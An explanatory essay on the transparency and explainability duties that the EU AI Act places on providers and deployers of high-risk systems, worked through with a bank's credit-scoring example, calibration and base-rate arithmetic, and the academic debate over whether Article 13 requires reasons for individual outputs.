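# Transparency and explainability in AI regulation: what it takes for deployers to understand an AI system's output

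## The transparency duty in the EU AI Act and the parties it binds

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last in August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed product requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires certain notices to the public for a further group of systems and leaves most of the rest alone.

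One of the product requirements, Article 13 on transparency, obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview traces such rules to the concern that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction, which makes it hard to judge whether, for example, a job applicant or someone claiming a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged.

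### High-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if the system is a product covered by the EU product safety legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is if the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

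Annex III classifies systems by their purpose, regardless of technique. A bank might use much the same statistical method to decide on loans and to choose which customers receive an advertisement, but only the first use would be high-risk. A filter also excludes systems that perform minor tasks in a listed area. For example, a tool that merely translates an application for public assistance is not high-risk, because the translation does not decide whether the applicant is eligible.

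### The parties, and a bank that buys a scoring system

A bank might buy a credit-scoring system from a software company and run it itself. The system scores each consumer loan applicant, and a loan officer looks at the score before deciding. Such a system is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists among its examples a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number meant to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Tools that only value collateral, or that track the bank's exposure after it has made the loan, fall outside the high-risk category.

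Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the software company is the *provider* because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. The loan applicant is the *affected person*, a term the Act uses but does not define.

These roles depend on what an organisation does. A bank that commissions its own scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it is on both sides of the provider's duty to inform the deployer. If a bank only buys finished scores from a credit agency, the system is still high-risk, but the agency is the deployer because it operates the system, and the bank is a third party that receives a number.

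The supervisor is normally a *market surveillance authority*, a national body with powers to check products on the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence over many systems built on general-purpose AI models where one company or group makes both the model and the system. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that company or group. The law firm Cooley notes that national authorities also keep primary competence over financial institutions, so an authority in the bank's own country would supervise it.

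### How a scoring model learns

Article 3 defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Parameters are numbers inside the model, and a simple scoring model shows what fitting them means. Such a model multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

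Here $x_1$ might be the applicant's income and $x_2$ the applicant's existing debt. The weights $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the parameters.

A training program sets the weights using the provider's records of past loans, which include whether each borrower repaid. It starts with arbitrary weights, calculates $p$ for the past borrowers, compares the results with what happened, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The provider then tests the model on records that it kept out of the training. For a new applicant, the system puts that person's facts into the finished formula and returns a number.

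Training brings predictions closer to past outcomes, so a weight records an association among past borrowers, whatever its cause, and does not supply a reason. With a formula this short, a reader who has the weights can at least see which facts raised the score and by how much. Many models are far harder to read. They may combine hundreds of decision trees, or pass the inputs through a neural network with millions of parameters, so that the effect of income on the score depends on the values of all the other inputs. An engineer with full access could replay the calculation step by step, but the resulting long list of multiplications and comparisons would not tell a loan officer why this applicant scored worse than the last one.

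The bank receives the score as a bare number. The loan officer can't know how often such scores are wrong, for which applicants the system works badly, or which facts affected the score most unless someone supplies that information. Article 13 makes the provider responsible for supplying most of it.

### What Article 13 requires

The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. It has three paragraphs.

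Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it ...". This is a requirement on the design of the product, so good documentation alone may not meet it. It concerns what deployers can interpret and gives the loan applicant nothing directly. The second sentence of the paragraph partly clarifies "sufficiently" by requiring the type and degree of transparency to be appropriate for the provider and the deployer to meet their own obligations under the Act. A deployer's duties are therefore one measure of what it needs to understand. Whether "interpret" also requires reasons for individual scores is disputed.

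Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use to accompany the system. The information in them must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand it. Conciseness and completeness are in tension, and the paragraph does not rank them. The instructions also help define the system's "intended purpose", which under Article 3 is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider of the scoring system specifies unsecured consumer loans, a bank that applies it to mortgages is using it outside its intended purpose.

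**Paragraph 3** lists the minimum contents of the instructions.

| Point | What the provider must set out | Qualification in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its identity and contact details | None |
| (b)(i)–(iii) | The intended purpose; the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and what may affect them; circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
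| (b)(iv) | The system's technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" |
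| (c) | Changes to the system that the provider had already planned at its first conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements before sale | "if any" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting the output | None |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None |
| (f) | How deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, the system's automatic records of its operation | "where relevant" |

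The points that bear most directly on understanding an output, (b)(iv) to (b)(vii), all carry a "where applicable" or a "when appropriate", whereas a provider must always state its system's accuracy and expected lifetime. A provider whose scoring system has no explanation function could therefore argue that point (b)(iv) does not apply to it. It would still have to comply with paragraph 1, which has no such qualification and requires that the bank be able to interpret the score.

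### What the deployer has to do with the information

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties under the Act. The bank must use the system according to its instructions for use. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor how the system operates and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authority. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

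Much of this depends on what the provider has disclosed. The bank can hardly tell whether its applicant data suit the system if the provider has not specified what data the system requires. Monitoring also depends on the provider's disclosures, since Article 26 requires the bank to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The bank can only recognise a rise in wrong predictions by comparing them with a stated level of accuracy. Where applicable, the bank must also use the Article 13 information in its data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people whose data it processes.

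A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the general monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs as part of the records it already holds under that law. These provisions change how the institution shows that it monitors the system, but they give it no other way to find out what a score means.

Article 14, on human oversight, connects the provider's duty with the deployer's. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limits and "correctly interpret" its output. They must also be able to disregard or override that output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The word "correctly", which does not appear in Article 13, implies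 that an overseer can misinterpret an output. For example, a loan officer might read a 20% risk of default as a prediction that the applicant will default.

The 2026 amendment to the Act relaxed a related duty on the general AI literacy of staff, so organisations no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the stricter demands on people who oversee high-risk systems remain. A bank therefore cannot use the relaxed literacy rule to excuse a loan officer who does not understand the system's scores.

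### The other transparency duty

Article 50 of the Act uses "transparency" in a second sense, which is telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or with material that one has made. According to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and providers of generative systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and must tell people who are exposed to their emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems.

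An Article 50 notice discloses that an AI system is in use or that content came from one. It need not help people interpret the system or its output. For example, a deployer of an emotion recognition system must disclose that it is operating, but not what it is for. Article 50 mainly protects the people who encounter the system or its output, while Article 13 serves the organisation that runs it.

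The bank may well come under both. If it puts a chatbot on its website, the chatbot's provider must make sure customers know that they are talking to an AI system. The scoring system never converses with applicants, so the chatbot rule does not apply to it. Applicants learn about the scoring system through Article 26, which requires the bank to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

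Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems. Announcements that the Act's transparency rules are now in effect refer to this article, not to the duty in Article 13, which does not apply yet.

### When the duty applies

Article 13 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products under Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 13.

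According to the legislators, the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists only one finished harmonised standard, on quality management. Official guidance on Article 13 is also still pending. In the general part of its May 2026 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission announced separate guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

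Under a transitional rule, if a provider lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The provider can keep selling units of the unchanged system under this exemption. A bank that buys an older scoring product in 2028 may therefore not be entitled to the Article 13 information, while a competitor that buys a newly launched product is. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

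### What the bank can and cannot see

Suppose the bank buys a scoring system that comes onto the market in 2028, with everything Article 13 requires. The bank has the scores, the instructions for use, the data it entered about each applicant and whatever logs are under its control. After some years it will also know which borrowers repaid. It normally cannot see the past loans from which the model learned or the parameters that turn an application into a score. The instructions must include information about the training data only "when appropriate", and they need not include the data themselves. When a loan officer has to give an applicant an answer, what must the bank be able to understand about the score without access to those loans or parameters?

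## How transparency, interpretability and explainability differ, and which the Act requires

Researchers and lawyers often use transparency, interpretability and explainability interchangeably, and the Act defines none of them. *Transparency* means making relevant information about a system available to those who need it, though this information need not include reasons for individual outputs. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a given person can work out what an output means or how the model produced it. A loan officer can do the first without the second, knowing exactly what a 17% risk of default means but not how the model arrived at it. *Explainability* is the capacity to give reasons for a particular output.

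Definitions vary in the literature. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) call a model interpretable if a reasonably skilled user can see how it derived the output from the input without added explanation. They count a linear regression that forecasts a country's population from past figures as interpretable. In their view, it becomes explainable only with an added tool that puts the relevant weights into intelligible form, because the bare weights would mean nothing to a layperson. They define an explainable system as one that generates something with the "syntactic form of an explanation". That test is too weak alone, because a system that printed an invented reason beside every score would pass it, so the reasons given must also be the ones on which the output actually depended.

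Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. If a self-driving car's display describes a stop for a pedestrian as lawful and safe, it justifies the stop without showing what in the calculation led to it. Similarly, if a bank tells an applicant that it never lends above a 15% risk of default, it justifies the refusal without explaining the applicant's risk score.

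### A published formula and a documented black box

Suppose a provider publishes its entire scoring formula:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-3 + 2d + 0.8m - 0.1y)}}$$

Here $d$ is the applicant's debt as a share of annual income, $m$ the number of missed payments in the past year and $y$ the number of years with the current employer. An applicant who owes half a year's income, missed one payment and has worked for their current employer for four years scores about 17%.

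The provider has disclosed the whole calculation. Yet a loan officer without statistical training may take the 0.8 to mean that a missed payment adds 80 percentage points to the risk. A missed payment actually multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, which for this applicant raises the probability from 8% to 17%. A statistician can work out how the model produced the score but the officer cannot, so the formula is interpretable, in that sense, only to the statistician. The provider could add a line to the officer's screen stating that the score would have been 8% without the missed payment. This would give the officer a reason they can understand, although the formula already contained that information.

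Another provider sells the bank a neural network and keeps its parameters secret, but documents its errors in full. The network's score is the probability that a borrower will default within twelve months. In tests on past loans, about 17 in every 100 borrowers with a score near 17% defaulted, but among the self-employed the figure was 25. The bank now knows what the score means, so it can set a lending limit and treat the scores of self-employed applicants with extra caution. But nobody at the bank can tell an applicant why she scored 17% and not 8%, and the provider's own engineers may not be able to either. The system's performance is transparent and the bank can interpret its output, but the system is not explainable.

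Reasons could not replace the error figures. If the provider gave a true reason for every score but withheld the error rates, the loan officer would know that the missed payment counted heavily, but not whether 17% or 40% of borrowers with that score go on to default.

### The wording of Article 13 and its recitals

Article 13(1) requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output. Gyevnar and colleagues complained that the 2021 proposal for the Act never defined "output", a word that engineers also use for quantities inside a model, such as feature weights. The final Act doesn't define it separately either, but its definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples, so the output in the bank's case is the score.

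The recitals, the numbered passages of the Act's preamble, are broader. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works", judge how well it performs and know its strengths and weaknesses. With the documented neural network, the bank would understand the system's strengths and limitations well, but not how it works. But the recital also lists what the instructions for use should cover: capabilities, limits, circumstances that create risks, planned changes and human oversight, including measures that help deployers interpret outputs. The list doesn't include reasons for individual outputs, so the recital seems to aim at an understanding of the system as a whole.

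Recital 27 includes "appropriate traceability and explainability" in its description of transparency, which summarises ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the Commission appointed. This is weak support for a right to reasons. The guidelines were voluntary, the recital itself describes their principles as non-binding, and a recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot create a duty that the article lacks. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) overstates the case when it says that the Act makes no reference to explainability, but it is right that the Act sets no tangible threshold for the transparency of high-risk systems.

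Article 13 uses the word "explain" in paragraph 3(b)(iv), which requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", a system's ability to help explain its output. This does not oblige the provider to build in that ability, and "where applicable" seems to presuppose that some lawful high-risk systems lack it.

That inference is open to doubt because point (b)(vii), on information for interpreting the output, also says "where applicable". There, the phrase cannot mean that a provider may leave deployers unable to interpret a score, because paragraph 1 forbids that. It may only exempt systems whose output needs no further information. The better textual argument is that the legislators used "explain" and "interpret" in separate points of the same list. If interpreting an output already meant having the reasons for it, point (iv) would add little to point (vii).

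### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The drafting history is also evidence against a general duty to explain. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the Commission's 2021 proposal beside the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the European Commission's page on Article 13 has the final wording. The drafts used "user" for what the Act now calls a deployer.

| Version | What transparency had to enable | Technical means | Explanation in the instructions for use |
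|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Not specified | No separate item |
| Parliament, 2023 | Providers and users can reasonably understand how the system functions | All available means, by the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make the output interpretable | The degree to which the system can explain its decisions |
| Final Act, 2024 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Not specified | "Where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output |

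Parliament's version set a strict standard for the technology but a mild one for the user, who needed to know only in general how the system works and what data it processes. Unlike the Commission's text, it also stated that the user should be able to explain the system's decisions to the affected person. But even Parliament qualified its item on explanation by putting "where appropriate" at the head of the list that included it.

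In the final negotiations, the negotiators dropped Parliament's definition of transparency and restored the Commission's sentence almost word for word. They kept a weaker version of an item on explanation. The law firm Schoenherr (2024) published a compromise text from January 2024 that marks which institution most of the provisions came from. The points on explaining and interpreting the output have no such mark, which suggests that the negotiators wrote new wording for them.

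Parliament's version included an obligation to use every available explanation technique, and the final text omits it, so it is hard to read Article 13(1) as imposing that obligation. Still, drafting history is only one aid to interpretation, and the negotiators may have dropped the sentence for other reasons, such as avoiding a definition that would become outdated.

Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet all the requirements in this part of the Act, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. If a simple explanation function became standard in credit-scoring products, a provider that left it out would therefore find it harder to argue that its system is "sufficiently transparent".

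The wording of Article 14, on human oversight, softened too. The 2021 proposal required overseers to be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which Gyevnar and colleagues considered impossible for black-box models. Parliament replaced "fully" with "sufficiently", and the final text uses "properly". The change suggests that the legislators expected opaque models to stay on the market and wrote a duty that overseers of such models could meet.

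### The argument that Article 13 requires reasons

There is nonetheless a serious argument for a duty to explain, and it starts from the wording of Article 13(1):

1. Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can use the output appropriately.
2. Deployers cannot use an output appropriately unless they can interpret it.
3. Deployers cannot interpret an output without the reasons for it.
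4. Providers must therefore design high-risk systems so that deployers can obtain those reasons.

Article 13(1) itself links interpreting an output to using it appropriately, so the argument depends on the claim that nobody can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it.

This is false as a general claim. The bank with the documented neural network knows what a 17% score means, how far to trust it and for which applicants to trust it less. It can lend sensibly on that basis. People likewise act on a forecast of a 30% chance of rain without knowing which measurements produced it.

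For some uses, though, the claim holds. Suppose the missed payment on an applicant's record was another bank's mistake. Article 14 requires that the loan officer overseeing the system be able to override the score, and the officer has to decide whether to do so. That comes down to whether the missed payment was a reason for this score and how much difference it made, which error rates for thousands of past borrowers can't show. An explanation function could show it, as could running the application again without the missed payment, if the system permits that. An officer who has neither cannot use this output appropriately, however good the documentation is.

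Other overrides require less. If the applicant signed a permanent employment contract yesterday, the officer only has to know that the system does not take contracts into account, which a list of its inputs would show.

Article 13(1) allows for this variation because it ties the degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. That section includes the deployer's duty to assign competent people to human oversight. Article 86, on explanations to affected persons, is in a later chapter, among the remedies. Parliament's version expressly tied transparency to such explanations, but the final version does not.

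The most defensible reading is therefore that a provider must make reasons available only where deployers cannot use or oversee the system properly without them. The applicant's claim to an explanation does not seem to add to the provider's duties to the bank under Article 13, though a court could take a broader view in light of Recital 72.

### Documentation and oversight in place of explanations

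*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023), a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, analyses the 2021 proposal and concludes that the Act neither requires explanation techniques nor bans black-box systems. The Act relies instead on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight. At the time, some people expected it to force providers to replace black-box models with transparent ones, while others hoped that explanation techniques would help black-box models comply. The paper adds that these techniques are still being researched and have technical limitations. If so, a duty to use them could oblige providers to supply unreliable explanations.

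Researchers inside the Commission are well placed to know what its proposal was meant to do, but their view does not bind a court. They wrote before the negotiators added the points on explaining and interpreting the output, but their main conclusion still holds because neither point requires the provider to use an explanation technique. Legal commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites the researchers for the related claim that the proposal secured some algorithmic transparency even before it contained a right to explanation.

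They treat human oversight as part of the reason explanation techniques are unnecessary, but the officer who suspects that a wrongly recorded payment affected a score cannot oversee that score without some explanation of it.

The proposal was described slightly differently at a December 2022 discussion held by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with a Commission director on the panel. According to CERRE's note on the event, *Towards an EU Regulatory Framework for AI Explainability* (2022), the proposal covered "global" explainability well, meaning an account of how a system works in general rather than the reasons for a single output. That fits the later wording of Recital 72, and it would give the bank a description of what the scoring system takes into account and broadly how, in addition to error rates.

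Gyevnar and colleagues, by contrast, find explainability requirements throughout the 2021 proposal. They disagree with Panigutti and colleagues partly over terminology. Gyevnar and colleagues count the instructions for use as a kind of explanation, one that exists before anyone runs the system, while Panigutti and colleagues would classify them as documentation. However, the instructions would not meet Gyevnar and colleagues' own definition of explainability, which calls for an automatically generated explanation that comes with the output.

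On oversight, the difference is substantive. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which Gyevnar and colleagues take to include explanation techniques. They cautiously infer that high-risk systems need explanations of outputs after the system produces them. The final wording only modestly supports this inference. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, "for example", the interpretation tools and methods "available". A provider could argue that this phrase covers existing tools and does not oblige it to create new ones.

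Commentary from 2026 uses the language of explanation freely but does not establish a duty to give reasons for each output:

- Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe the focus of Article 13 as the deployer's understanding of the system's capabilities and of the limits of its performance. They propose a card to accompany each explanation and suggest that it "could help" providers comply, which falls short of calling it mandatory.
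- *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies three layers of "explanation duties" in the Act, running from technical documentation to explanations for affected persons. Under Articles 13 and 14, however, it lists the system's capabilities, limitations and purpose, guidance on interpreting outputs, and oversight measures. A provider could supply all of these without explaining a single score.
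- *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a compliance checklist for recruitment systems, and its item on Article 13(1) closely follows the legal text. A provider that wants to know whether its tool must explain why one candidate ranked below another will not find the answer in that item.

### Explanations under the provider's control

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) dispute the assumption behind all these readings that an explanation, where the Act requires one, would make a system more transparent. They argue that transparency originally meant disclosure, which lets outsiders see the documents, data or code and judge for themselves. Explanation follows what they call a logic of communication, in which the party that holds the secret describes it to others and decides what to include. They compare this to the European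 Central Bank's response to pressure for more openness. The bank argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which, in their view, let it keep control over what it revealed.

The same thing happens with AI systems, they argue, but by technical means. A post-hoc explanation is computed afterwards for a model that is not itself readable. It often comes from a separate, simpler model, which may not use the same input features. The provider has a stake in what the explanation shows, and outsiders cannot compare it with the original model while that model stays secret. Explanations can also strengthen the case for secrecy, because disclosure seems redundant once a provider offers an explanation instead.

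Busuioc and colleagues find three possible readings of Article 13(1) in the 2021 proposal. A provider might only have to tell users how to read the output, with a warning about possible biases and underlying assumptions. It might have to explain how the system arrives at its results. Or it might have to disclose information about the system itself and its decision logic. The wording allows all three, so providers have wide latitude to choose among them. They could comply with the rules on instructions for use "in an entirely black-box fashion", by telling users how to interact with the system and supplying statistics about its outputs. The sentence in Article 13(1) is almost unchanged in the final Act, so the criticism of its vagueness still applies.

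Their example of the stakes is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

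The best reply is that disclosure often fails the person who has to use the output. The loan officer had the complete published formula and still misread the weight for missed payments, and the millions of parameters in a neural network would help even less. Busuioc and colleagues accept that laypeople may not understand disclosed material, but answer that journalists, researchers and regulators can examine it on the public's behalf. They call disclosure necessary but not sufficient.

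On that view, though, disclosure and explanation serve different people, and a law can require both. The Act requires both to a limited extent. Providers must draw up technical documentation that authorities can use to assess the system, and give deployers a shorter account in the instructions for use. Article 13(2) also requires the information for deployers to be "correct", so a provider whose instructions misstate how the system reaches its scores breaches the Act even if the error goes undetected.

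The provider's claims are hard to check, and here the objection still holds. It applies to documentation as well as explanations, since the provider also compiles the error rates. But the bank can check error rates more easily than explanations. After a few years, it can compare the default rate the provider stated for each range of scores with the rate among its own borrowers. Those repayment records do not show why the model gave one applicant a particular score. To test a stated reason, the bank would have to run altered applications through the system, which the provider may not allow.

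## What there is to understand about an output

A loan officer who sees a 17% risk of default on the screen could ask several separate questions about that number. The table matches seven of them to the information that Article 13(3), in the European Commission's current text, requires in the instructions for use.

| What the deployer may ask | A possible answer for the bank | Item of Article 13(3) |
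|---|---|---|
| What quantity does the output stand for? | The probability that the borrower defaults within twelve months | (b)(vii), helped by the intended purpose in (b)(i) |
| How often are such outputs wrong, and for whom? | Near a score of 17%, 17 in 100 borrowers defaulted, but 25 in 100 of the self-employed | (b)(ii) overall, (b)(v) for groups |
| Is this case of a kind the provider tested? | The tests covered residents with at least two years of credit history | (b)(vi), and (b)(ii) on circumstances that affect accuracy |
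| What change in the input would change the output? | Without the missed payment, the score would be 8% | No item requires an answer; (b)(iv) and (d) cover any function that gives one |
| Which inputs drove it? | Compared with a typical applicant, mainly the missed payment | As for a change in the input |
| How did the model compute it? | The formula and its weights | None |
| Why did training produce a model that does this? | Past borrowers who had missed payments defaulted more often | None, though (b)(vi) may yield facts about the training data |

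Which inputs drove a score and what would change it are separate questions that can have different answers. In the published scoring formula, the applicant at 17% owed half a year's income, which added 1.0 to the sum, and had missed one payment, which added 0.8. Debt contributes most if the applicant is compared with someone who owes nothing. If the comparison is with a typical applicant who also owes half a year's income, debt contributes nothing and the missed payment is the main driver. Reporting the drivers therefore requires choosing a comparison, while calculating the effect of deleting the missed payment does not. SHAP, a widely used method of dividing the credit for an output among its inputs, uses the average prediction as its comparison, as Günther and colleagues explain.

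Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) developed a similar list in *Questioning the AI*. They compiled user questions from the research literature and expanded the list after interviewing 20 designers at IBM. Its nine categories include what the output is, how well the system performs, why it made a given prediction and what would have to change for a different one. The interviews were with designers, so their evidence about users' needs is second-hand.

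Research on explanation methods focuses on only some of these questions. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) compared the question bank with studies of explanations for language-processing systems. It estimated that 0.77% of the studies tried to answer questions about the output, such as what it means, and 2.03% tried to answer questions about performance. Documentation can also answer users' questions. For questions about the output, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) refers designers to model cards, which are standardised descriptions of a model. But a provider that adds an explanation tool to its product may still have told the bank using it nothing about what the score means.

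### How to read a flag

Suppose the system shows no score and only flags applicants as risky. According to the instructions for use, in tests it flagged 80% of the borrowers who later defaulted and 10% of those who didn't. The bank has 10,000 applicants, 5% of whom will default.

| | Will default | Will repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
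| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flagged applicants, 400 will default, so a flag means a 30% chance of default. Without a flag the chance is about 1%. The general formula, with $b$ for the share of applicants who default, is:

$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}$$

At a bank where 10% of applicants default, an applicant with the same flag has a 47% chance of defaulting, and where only 2% default, the chance is 14%. The system is identical in all three cases, but the proportion of good applicants it could flag by mistake differs.

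The bank can now interpret the flag without knowing why the system raised it. To do this, it needed the default rate among its own applicants, which the provider could not supply. Even the bank has to estimate that rate, since its records show repayment only for people it lent to. The calculation also assumes that the system catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of other applicants at this bank, as it did in the tests. Those rates may not hold if the bank's applicants differ from those in the tests.

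Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires the provider to state the system's level of accuracy, "including its metrics", but leaves the choice of metrics to the provider. The system in the table is right about 8,950 of the 10,000 applicants, so the provider could truthfully report an accuracy of 89.5%. A loan officer who read that figure might well assume that a flag is almost certainly right, although 70% of flags are wrong. A system that never flagged anyone would be useless, but its accuracy would be higher, at 95%. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, proposes guidelines on suitable metrics for each area of use. For a system that flags people, the bank needs to know at least the share of defaulters it catches and the share of good borrowers it flags by mistake.

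### Calibration and its limits

A system that gives a probability can spare the bank this calculation, provided that its scores are calibrated. Calibration is the match between predicted and observed frequencies: among borrowers who score 20%, about 20% default. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the subject, give the exact condition, which in the bank's case is:

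$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{score} = v) = v \quad \text{for every score } v \text{ that the system gives}$$

Calibration lets a deployer act on a score without adjusting it. Suppose the bank earns €500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €2,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default risk of 20%, so with calibrated scores it should lend below 20% and refuse above it. With uncalibrated scores, the right cutoff could be anywhere. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that treating calibrated predictions as the true probabilities is the best policy on average for anyone who has no other information. A loan officer often has other information, such as a new employment contract.

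Calibrated scores can still be uninformative. If 5% of all applicants default, a system that gives every applicant a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. Simeone uses the same kind of predictor to show that calibration differs from accuracy. The bank also needs to know how well the scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay.

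Calibration also holds only on average over everyone with the same score. If 1,000 applicants score 20%, and 162 of the 900 employees and 38 of the 100 self-employed default, the total of 200 matches the prediction. But the default rate is 18% for the employees and 38% for the self-employed. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) similarly finds that decisions based on calibrated clinical predictions do no harm overall, compared with treating everyone or no one, but can harm subgroups. A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires predicted and actual rates to match within each of many groups, which the provider or the bank still has to choose.

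Now suppose a second system takes employment status into account and gives these employees 18% and the self-employed 38%. A self-employed applicant then has a risk of 20% according to one system and 38% according to the other, even though both systems are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu make the same point with two rain forecasts, explaining that each number is an average over a different set of cases. This fits the argument of *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) that predicted probabilities are products of a prediction method and are useful because they match frequencies. The score thus describes the people whom the system groups with the applicant, and is not a fact about her in the way that her income is.

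Scores calibrated on the provider's past borrowers can also be wrong for a bank with a different default rate, for the same reason that the flag's meaning changed. Gopalan and Hu add that calibration is surprisingly hard to measure. Under the most common measure, the expected calibration error, a tiny change in the predictions can greatly change the result. If the instructions for use give a single calibration figure, the bank should find out how the provider calculated it and on which borrowers.

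### The claim that reliability is enough

If a bank can use flags and scores sensibly without reasons, perhaps it never needs reasons. In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2025) defends a theory of this kind, *computational reliabilism*. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. The person need not know how it works. Schnurr's reading of Article 13 is close to this position. He argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally also satisfy the requirement on interpreting its output, though some areas of use may need interpretable models or explanation methods.

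Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not make an algorithm reliable. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By his account it was right about 95% of the time, but he denies that Wu and Zhang had any justification for believing that someone is a criminal based on their face. Because developers can produce high accuracy by selecting the data and tuning the settings, he also asks for evidence about how people built, used and maintained the algorithm, and whether it meets the standards of the relevant experts.

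A bank would struggle to apply that test. Much of the evidence about how the provider built the system belongs in the technical documentation, and Schnurr points out that the Act requires providers to share only part of this documentation with deployers. The bank gets the accuracy figures but may not get the evidence Durán would need to believe them.

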